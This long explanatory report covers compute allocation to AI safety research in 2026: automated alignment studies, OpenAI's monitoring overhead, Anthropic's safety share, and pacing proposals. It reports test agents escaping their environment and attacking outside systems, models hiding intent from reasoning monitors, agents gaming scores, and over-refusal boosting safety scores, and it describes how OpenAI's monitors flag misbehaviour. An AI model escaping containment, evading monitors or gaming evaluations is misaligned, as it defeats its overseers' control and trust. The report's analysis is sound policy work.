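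The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method closed on each of three to five safety benchmarks, then combined the results with a geometric mean. Closing 40 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another, for example, gives √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20 percent. The combined score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so agents can't succeed by improving only one. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2 percent of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap on a third by 12 percent.

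In the main experiment, the leading method for each of the ten failures improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best score on each failure is also partly luck, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy attempts. On three of the seven failures, the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both passed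 the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a full 48-hour run with five agents cost at most $960. A single human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. Training the 150 or so models in a run would cost about $150 at Epoch AI's H100 price. Running the agents therefore made up most of the computing bill, so a share of compute reserved for training would not cover most of this kind of safety research.

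Further attempts may have brought little extra safety. Chen and colleagues had an auditing model converse with the trained models and rate their worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winning method 2.1. On deception, the middling method did about as well as the winner. This check covered only four methods for each of two failures, so Chen and colleagues treat the question as open. In another test, on sycophancy, extra attempts did not make up for a poor approach. Agents limited to one simple type of training proposed more methods than any other group but closed only 4.5 percent of the gap, compared with 26.4 percent for agents free to choose any type.

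Chen and colleagues had more success on a large commercial model than the April study did. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set brought the model's safety score to 65 percent, close to the released model's 72 percent. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the score covers only the ten chosen failures. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

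### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems where success is much harder to measure. They took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One paper, by a team that included researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how a model for tables of data could detect when new data differ from what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and time on AI chips. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

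The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the two papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections, and objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow and unclear writing.

More compute would probably not have helped, since both agents left over half of their credits unspent. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human graders, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

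Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw similar failures, so the choice of model and software is unlikely to explain the result. They plan further tests with newer models.

The two sets of results are compatible. Chen's agents could find out within an hour or so whether an idea had worked, while those of Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer. The formula can include this difference by splitting labour into judgement J, which people supply, and engineering E, which agents can supply:

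output = (0.25/J + 0.25/E + 0.5/C)^(−1).

With J fixed at 1, unlimited engineering and compute raise output to at most 4, twice the earlier ceiling. To go beyond that, a company would need more people with good judgement, or agents that have it.

AI agents may acquire research judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the human in 64 percent of them, compared with 51 percent for the company's best model five months earlier. Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, so this does not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers overall. The improvement over five months is more informative. Anthropic also writes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but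 still requires compute. If so, safety teams can use far more chips than they could a few years ago, and they spend more of their time deciding which experiments are worth running.

A company could also produce more safety research without becoming safer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, research by agents may look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so the developer could be wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Extra compute makes this worse if it increases the number of results faster than people's ability to check them.

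### Safety work that makes models more capable

The best-known case of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's choices between its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful, and so easier to sell. In Anthropic's April study, spillover counted toward the score, because agents succeeded by making the stronger model better at chat, mathematics or coding. A method that does this could help people supervise a model more capable than themselves, and could also help a company train such a model.

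In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests in areas including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighting that captured as much of the difference between models as possible, about 71 percent. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and zero means they are unrelated.

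Many researchers used MT-Bench, which rates answers in conversation, to measure alignment with human preferences. Its scores had a 78.7 percent correlation with general capabilities and a 79.8 percent correlation with training compute. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the correlation with capabilities was 62.1 percent. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better alignment score and claim progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

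Unsurprisingly, these two benchmarks reward capability, since people prefer competent answers. The correlations do not show that safety research makes models more capable, because capability may be raising the safety scores. For compute allocation, they mainly imply that a rising score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a safety team used its chips well. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove a benchmark is good either.

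Chen's study gives more direct evidence because it compares the same model before and after safety training. With the chosen methods, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held steady or rose for eight of the ten failures, and scores on school mathematics did so for seven. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. These methods passed the study's check for lost abilities because the check used only 200 test prompts and could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Lost usefulness seems to be the bigger problem for this kind of safety training.

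Spillover therefore depends on the project. Some 2026 proposals for required shares try to limit it, and Gan finds that it can make a fixed share much more costly. But a strict rule against any gain in capability could favour methods that make models worse. The simplest way to score well on some safety benchmarks is to refuse more requests. In one of Chen's tests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 percent of the safety gap, while the other methods closed 29 percent.

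## From July 2026: Companies move compute to safety and publish first figures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and used more compute to monitor its models. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, published the share of its research compute that goes to safety.

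### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code and then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one, according to its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The post also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. This method trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, many of which involve running code.

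OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, while it did smaller runs and checked how the models behaved. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Much of the other work on Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, also stopped, because OpenAI concluded on 7 August that the model might be able to break into well-defended systems without human help and required its strictest security for every job that used it. Engineers had to move these jobs to more secure environments before they could resume, and they gave priority to safety and alignment work. This is the clearest reallocation in the post, because a safety experiment on Astra could start while capability experiments were still waiting.

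How much compute OpenAI moved is unknown. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported for Time that the company had "shifted resources towards safety", but OpenAI's post gives no amount. A pause in training does not automatically give safety researchers more chips, because OpenAI could have used the freed chips for customers or smaller training runs, or left them idle while engineers rebuilt the clusters.

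Sam Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that she argued a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard instead of delaying for a fixed period. The open-ended hold on the large run was better by that test than the two-week pause, though OpenAI's post sets no measurable standard for lifting the hold.

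### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute to search the model's reasoning and actions for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

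Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on its internal use of frontier models and its most advanced reinforcement learning. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It also monitors all other use of Astra with tools.

Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, though OpenAI notes that the cost varies a lot between jobs. ARY News described this as "an additional 20 percent more in computing power", which sounds like a fifth of everything OpenAI has. Suppose that monitored inference takes a share m of the company's compute. The monitors then take 0.2m, so if m is 20 percent, they take 4 percent of the total. Even if every chip ran either monitored inference or a monitor, we would have

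m + 0.2m = 1,

and the monitors would take 0.2/1.2, or 16.7 percent. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its compute it monitors. A spokesperson said that the cost comes from internal research and that customers will not pay for it.

The overhead is also separate from the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged to superintelligence alignment in 2023. OpenAI later interpreted that pledge more broadly, so it might try to count monitoring towards it. But researchers can't learn how to train a model that wouldn't steal data just by catching one that does.

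Monitoring also slows research. On a fixed number of chips, the monitored work has to shrink to 83 percent (1/1.2) of its former size. Monitoring gives OpenAI a better chance of catching misbehaviour, but no guarantee. OpenAI found in 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning "does not eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent". The detectors that inspect internal activity may partly make up for this, because they do not depend on what the model writes.

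### Six percent of research compute

On 17 September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI itself does, how well Anthropic oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic included compute partly because it is one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

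The compute figures are a snapshot of 13 to 20 July. About 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that the share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself.

Press accounts disagree about what the second figure, 12 percent, measures. Like Soni, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and the Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* ("Anthropic presents") report it as the safety share of AI-led research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research, which is consistent with this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-led research made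 up 12 percent of all research compute. Soni's reading is very probably right, since several outlets reported it at the time and EconoTimes published its version five weeks later.

If so, the two percentages limit how much of the research AI was leading. Let a be the AI-led share of research compute and h the safety share of the rest. Then

0.12a + h(1 − a) = 0.06.

Because h cannot be negative, a can be at most one half. If a was 26 percent, the same as the share of research work that Anthropic says Claude "leads", h was about 4 percent. Safety may have a larger share of AI-led research because people still direct the biggest training runs, which use a lot of compute and mostly serve capability. This is a guess, but the agents that Chen and colleagues used for safety research show that some safety work suits AI well.

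Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, and therefore calls its figures conservative. If such work took 10 percent of research compute, splitting it evenly between the two categories would raise the safety share from 6 to 11 percent. But the 6 percent would overstate the extra effort if it included work Anthropic needed to do anyway before selling a model.

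Monitoring is another large item that a company could put in either category. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitor screened each action before it was taken. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. If Anthropic's monitors counted as safety research and used as much compute as OpenAI's relative to the inference they monitor, they would account for the whole 6 percent once monitored inference reached 30 percent of research compute, though they may well use less. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for audited disclosures, lists monitors that check for misuse separately from research, which makes companies easier to compare.

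Anthropic also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on human expertise, Business Today reports. Publishing the number of safety researchers would help. If they made up 20 percent of the research staff and used 6 percent of the compute, each safety researcher would have about a quarter as much compute as a colleague working on capability. But this caveat matters less as agents take over more of the research.

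### What one week can show

A single week gives a baseline, but the safety share can change even if safety research doesn't. Suppose Anthropic uses 100 units of compute for research, including 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. When the run ends and its chips switch to serving customers, safety research still uses 6 units, but its share rises from 6 to 10 percent. When the next large run starts, the share falls again. An average over several months would be much more informative.

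The measured week ended before Anthropic disclosed, in late July, that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, so the figure excludes any compute the company moved to safety afterwards. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly. A second measurement could show a change if the company classified work in the same way.

For now, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's classification. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Business Today reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that the industry lacks standard methods. Without standard methods, a rival could report 10 percent by counting more of its work as safety.

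No other leading developer seems to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI's monitoring overhead is measured against a different total, and its August post does not give the share of compute used for safety research. The day before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and described six cases. Those reports may reveal more about how well safeguards work than a compute share would, but they do not show how much research OpenAI is doing to improve the safeguards.

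### Safety research in Anthropic's accounts

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale does not give the proportion of compute that goes to safety either. It shows how quickly the compute bill has grown, and Tom's Hardware used it to estimate the bill's main components.

| Anthropic's spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
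| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

On these estimates, about 70 cents of each additional dollar went to training, research and internal use, raising their share of the bill from about half to two thirds. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 at the start of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so it could afford far more research.

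If safety gets 6 percent of research compute, and research gets 66 percent of all compute, safety gets about 4 percent of the total. This is close to the 5 percent that Gan assumed in his reference case. The estimate is rough because the prospectus covers six months instead of one week, and some of the company's internal use of Claude is not AI research.

The amount of money is still large. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. That averages about $770 million a week. If the split was the same as in the first half, about $30 million a week went to safety research and about $480 million to Anthropic's other research and internal use. The weekly safety figure is a little less than Britain's Alignment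 Project awarded in its entire first round.

At this rate of growth, later percentages will be hard to judge on their own. If Anthropic's research compute grows fourfold in a year, the safety share could fall from 6 to 1.5 percent even if safety researchers have as much compute as before. Anthropic would therefore also need to publish its total research compute for readers to tell whether safety research was growing.

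### Amodei's two essays

In August Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for regulation and a coordinated slowdown across the industry. Pacing means deliberately delaying the development of AI with a given capability. The news agency ANI listed the essay's three steps as independent evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

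ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the main purpose of the slowdown was to let safety measures catch up. According to Globes, Amodei also wanted to slow how fast models improve without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but press accounts of the essay mention no commitment to a compute share.

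Anthropic's measurement post, published five days later, came closer to one. According to EconoTimes, it discussed reserving compute for safety work, which would be a compute floor, and limiting the share available to AI research agents. That limit would be a cap only on agents, so people could still use the same chips for capability research. Anthropic adopted neither measure, but wrote that compute "could be a critical lever in a future pacing effort", in a passage Wheatley quotes. It also expected its published figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing, but did not commit to a new safety share.

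Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more specific about law. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Amodei wants any federal law to contain at least five elements, including independently audited risk assessments, testing, and evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law. These provisions would require companies to examine and disclose risks, but would not by themselves move any chips to safety research.

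Amodei also writes in the second essay that the risk depends heavily on how companies build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first, though he promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. If Amodei is right, a company can reduce most of the risk by using the time for testing, monitoring and security, but if Mowshowitz is right, it also needs compute for a great deal of research on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

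Mowshowitz supports the evaluators, but writes that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Limited access could also affect the 6 percent figure, because an evaluator can check the classification only by seeing what the projects were for. That information may be among a company's most closely guarded secrets.

Other critics point to the compute that Anthropic spends on speeding up its own research. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed this spending among his reasons to doubt the company's intentions, along with its deals for $500 billion of compute. Amodei replied that both were ordinary, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another post by Mowshowitz. He also listed costly choices that Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies.

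In November METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had interviewed staff and seen internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic redacted much of the published report, partly to avoid helping others go faster, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR also did some of the work before Amodei's first essay, so the estimate is a poor test of whether his appeal had any effect. If the estimate is right, a six-month safety project now has to keep up with about as much capability progress as Anthropic used to make in a year.

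## August–November 2026: Proposals for required shares

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. As IFP noted, the request was broad enough to cover many policies. The AI Futures Project spent most of a week drafting some and published them in August as *How to pace the US frontier*. In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a simpler rule on the group's blog. Both proposals would make companies use less of their compute to develop stronger models and more to serve customers and study safety.

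### Floors of 70 and 25 percent

The August proposal would require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent to do safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that do research. Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check the shares.

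Either floor alone would slow capability research if the government set it high enough. The AI Futures Project prefers to combine them because serving customers brings in revenue, while some safety research needs a great deal of compute. It also suggests a customer floor of 100 percent until better rules are ready. That would amount to a pause, since a company would have to idle any chips its customers did not use. Even then, staff could find ways to run existing models with less compute, and a company that saw the pause coming could generate training data in advance.

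To meet the floors, Anthropic would have to double its customer share, which was at most about 34 percent in the first half of 2026, and increase its safety share sixfold, from perhaps 4 percent. A quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 55 Isambard-AIs. If that is more than its safety researchers can use, the company could donate compute to outside non-profits instead under the proposal.

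The customer floor has a loophole, because work for customers can also contribute to capability research. A company could sell model access to an outside firm, then buy the training data the firm generates with it. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

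It assumes that the federal government would enforce the floors, though it says state governments or an agreement between companies might be enough for some of its proposals. Congress would probably need to override a presidential veto to pass a strong law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that to be hard even after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections.

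### Publication instead of a test for safety

A safety floor normally needs a definition of safety research, which was the hardest part of OpenAI's pledge to pin down. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could apply one, because companies know far more than auditors about what a project is for and most research probably improves both safety and capability. It proposes that companies publish the code and results of all work done with the safety compute, an idea it credits to Evan Hubinger. Auditors would mainly have to check that companies had published the work.

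The publication rule is meant to remove the reward for cheating. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million in compute and reveals a way to make models more capable. The discovery might be worth $30 million to the company if only its own models have it, but $5 million if every rival can copy it. The company would make $20 million by keeping the result secret but lose $5 million if it had to publish. Publication also lets outsiders notice if a company uses its safety compute for something else entirely.

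This incentive is weaker than it looks, because the company has to spend the compute on published work anyway. Dropping the capability experiment wouldn't save the $10 million, since the company would have to run a safety experiment instead. If that experiment brought in nothing, the published capability result would be worth $5 million more to the company. Publication removes the competitive advantage of capability research, but the company still has some financial reason to do it, and any resulting capability gains will spread to every developer.

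The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5 percent. This partly addresses the risk that companies would in effect spend the whole share on capability research, because so low a floor would do little damage if they did. The government would then adjust the rules until the floor seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise it to about 25 percent. The group recommends trying a floor of 5 to 20 percent now, mainly because nobody has worked out the details of publication.

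Companies could withhold some material. The government would approve certain exceptions in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for others case by case. Companies would also need an exception to withhold safety results that could help attackers. The auditors would see the complete records of the work and have instructions to make sure companies published any capability progress.

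Requiring publication may also make the research less relevant. A company that has to publish everything will keep its best algorithms and production code out of its safety experiments. Researchers would then test their methods on older or simpler systems, and the results may not carry over to production, as happened with the best method from Anthropic's April study. Strict publication rules make the floor easier to enforce, and the AI Futures Project is unsure how to balance that against the usefulness of the research.

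The paper presents another arrangement as competitive with this one. The research could stay private while auditors checked that it was about safety and estimated the value to the company of any capability discoveries. The government would adjust the floor according to those gains. Researchers could then work on production systems, but auditors would again have to judge what counts as safety research.

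### From two floors to one cap

In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a single cap on capability research in place of the two floors. Companies would first publish regular, audited accounts of how they use their compute and then move compute away from capability research. The shares below are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer service that feeds into training | 66 percent | 20 percent |
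| Other customer service | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

In this example, capability research loses 46 percentage points of the compute. Customers get 32 of those points, and research with little effect on capability gets only seven. That research's share almost triples but is still less than half of the 25 percent that the August proposal would require for safety. A cap alone does not guarantee even this increase, because a company could give all the freed compute to customers.

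Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes training, experiments, data generation, and the company's internal use of AI agents for research. They admit there are many edge cases, but think the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability gains with compute outside the cap.

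This definition puts some useful safety research at a disadvantage. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback would have counted against the cap because of its spillover. A company could count such work towards its safety floor under the August rules if it published the results, but under the November cap it would compete with the next large training run for a fifth of the company's compute or less.

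### How much time a fixed share buys

The AI Futures Project's model starts the floors when AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The model assumes that safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute directly on them would, which makes the effective capability share 10 percent. In this projection, most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. The group separately estimates that if China does not regulate its own developers, American pacing could gain at most about a year.

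For the November version, Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI improves itself so quickly that its capabilities rise very steeply. They call the estimate rough and say that a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking control from people. Governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as an international treaty.

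A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose a company's total compute quadruples every year and its capability share falls from 66 to 15 percent. Capability research gets back to its starting amount of compute after t years, where

4ᵗ = 66/15, so t = ln 4.4 / ln 4 ≈ 1.07 years.

Every later amount also arrives about 13 months late. The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for slower growth.

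| Capability share falls from 66 percent to | Delay if total compute triples yearly | Delay if it quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (November example) | 13 months | 10 months |
| 15 percent (November cap) | 16 months | 13 months |
| 10 percent (August floors, with spillover) | 21 months | 16 months |
| 5 percent (August floors, without spillover) | 28 months | 22 months |

With fourfold growth, the assumed spillover shortens the delay from the August proposal by about six months. Halving the cap also adds only six months of delay, however low the cap already is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses similar reasoning to argue that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than one might expect.

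A constant cap therefore works like a single delay. After the initial drop, compute for capability research grows as fast as the company's total compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If a company's total compute quadruples every year, the government would have to halve the cap every year to slow growth that much, so that compute for capability research only doubled.

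These figures assume that progress simply follows compute, and the real delay could be longer or shorter. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models a tenfold cut for a project that can keep building on models it has already trained. If a new capability instead requires training from scratch, the project has to repeat all that work with fewer chips, so the cut would probably delay it longer than the paper estimates. But AI may help researchers make more progress with each chip-hour, which would shorten the delay.

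### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

METR's November study of Anthropic, whose main conclusions are quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that AI is already speeding up AI development. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of capability benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably explains most of the acceleration today, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

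METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80 percent of the current acceleration but considers the number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed can differ from the whole company's. The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement.

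The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. There are two possible explanations for the lower figure: the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Readers cannot settle this themselves because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

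The finding does not mean that compute has stopped mattering. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, and the AI agents that help with research run on chips too. It does mean that a cap on training runs alone would miss an important source of progress. Dean and Larsen's cap covers the agents as well, and a rough formula shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that

research speed ∝ (agents)^0.25 × (compute for training and experiments)^0.5.

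The first exponent is low because many agents working in parallel are less useful than a few much faster ones. If a cap cuts the compute for training and experiments by a factor of 4.4 but leaves the compute for agents unchanged, research slows by a factor of 2.1. If Anthropic now works at twice its former pace, this cap would slow it to about 95 percent of the former pace. Anthropic could then use some of the freed chips to double its number of agents, which would raise that to 113 percent. A cap that cuts both kinds of compute by a factor of 4.4 slows research by a factor of three, which would leave Anthropic at about two thirds of its former pace.

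The exponents are guesses, but covering the agents closes a large gap for any plausible values. A cap still limits only the number of chips. Better models will do more research on the same chips, so the government would have to lower the cap over time to keep progress at the same speed.

The AI Futures Project describes another option, which would limit the quality of the agents. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If the pace of progress doubles, a nine-month-old model is as far behind the newest one as an 18-month-old model used to be, so the rule becomes stricter as AI progress accelerates. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and might need to make exceptions for safety work.

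### Waiting for a threshold

IFP proposes preparing to reallocate compute, but not doing so yet. It does not think the automation of AI research currently justifies reallocation, because faster progress could bring economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Under its proposal, experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to customers, new applications, safety research or society's defences.

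The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body in the Department of Commerce, would write the guidelines with advice from companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, human oversight of automated research, the right balance between capability and safety work, and how to move chips and researchers without ruining the companies. IFP sees the guidelines mainly as practice in planning for a sudden jump in capability, and would not require anyone to follow them exactly.

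IFP also sets conditions for government policy in the meantime. Policies should target only serious and irreversible harms, keep existing AI spreading, and have few downsides if the risks never appear. They should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could misuse. The August floors fail at least the condition on downsides, because if automated research turned out to be harmless, a company limited to 5 percent for capability research would have delayed useful models for nothing.

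A threshold might also be easier to agree on than a fixed share. People who expect AI to accelerate dramatically would get a rule that takes effect when it does. Sceptics could accept the same rule because they think AI will never reach the threshold. This only works if both sides can tell when a company has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's own experience suggests they may not be able to. In August it told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested calling it roughly two. According to ETV Bharat, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall.

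In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Suppose a rule took effect when AI progress doubled. It would not yet apply on METR's later estimate of 1.9, but it would if regulators used the upper end of the confidence interval (1.5 to 2.8). The guidelines would have to specify in advance which figure to use, or the company and its regulator could spend months arguing about it while progress continued.

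The AI Futures Project worries about the same delay in its own plan. If the government waits for general agreement that AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, AI may by then have passed more dangerous ones. In August, the project's members disagreed about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately. By November, one of them was calling for companies to begin pacing as soon as possible (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

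### Fixed shares and risk limits

Even if everyone agreed on when to start, a constant share would slow AI mostly in the early period, when models are less dangerous, as the AI Futures Project concedes. A month of delay later would be worth more, because more capable models could help with safety research. The group would therefore prefer a limit on risk if the government could run one well. Under that limit, outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set level.

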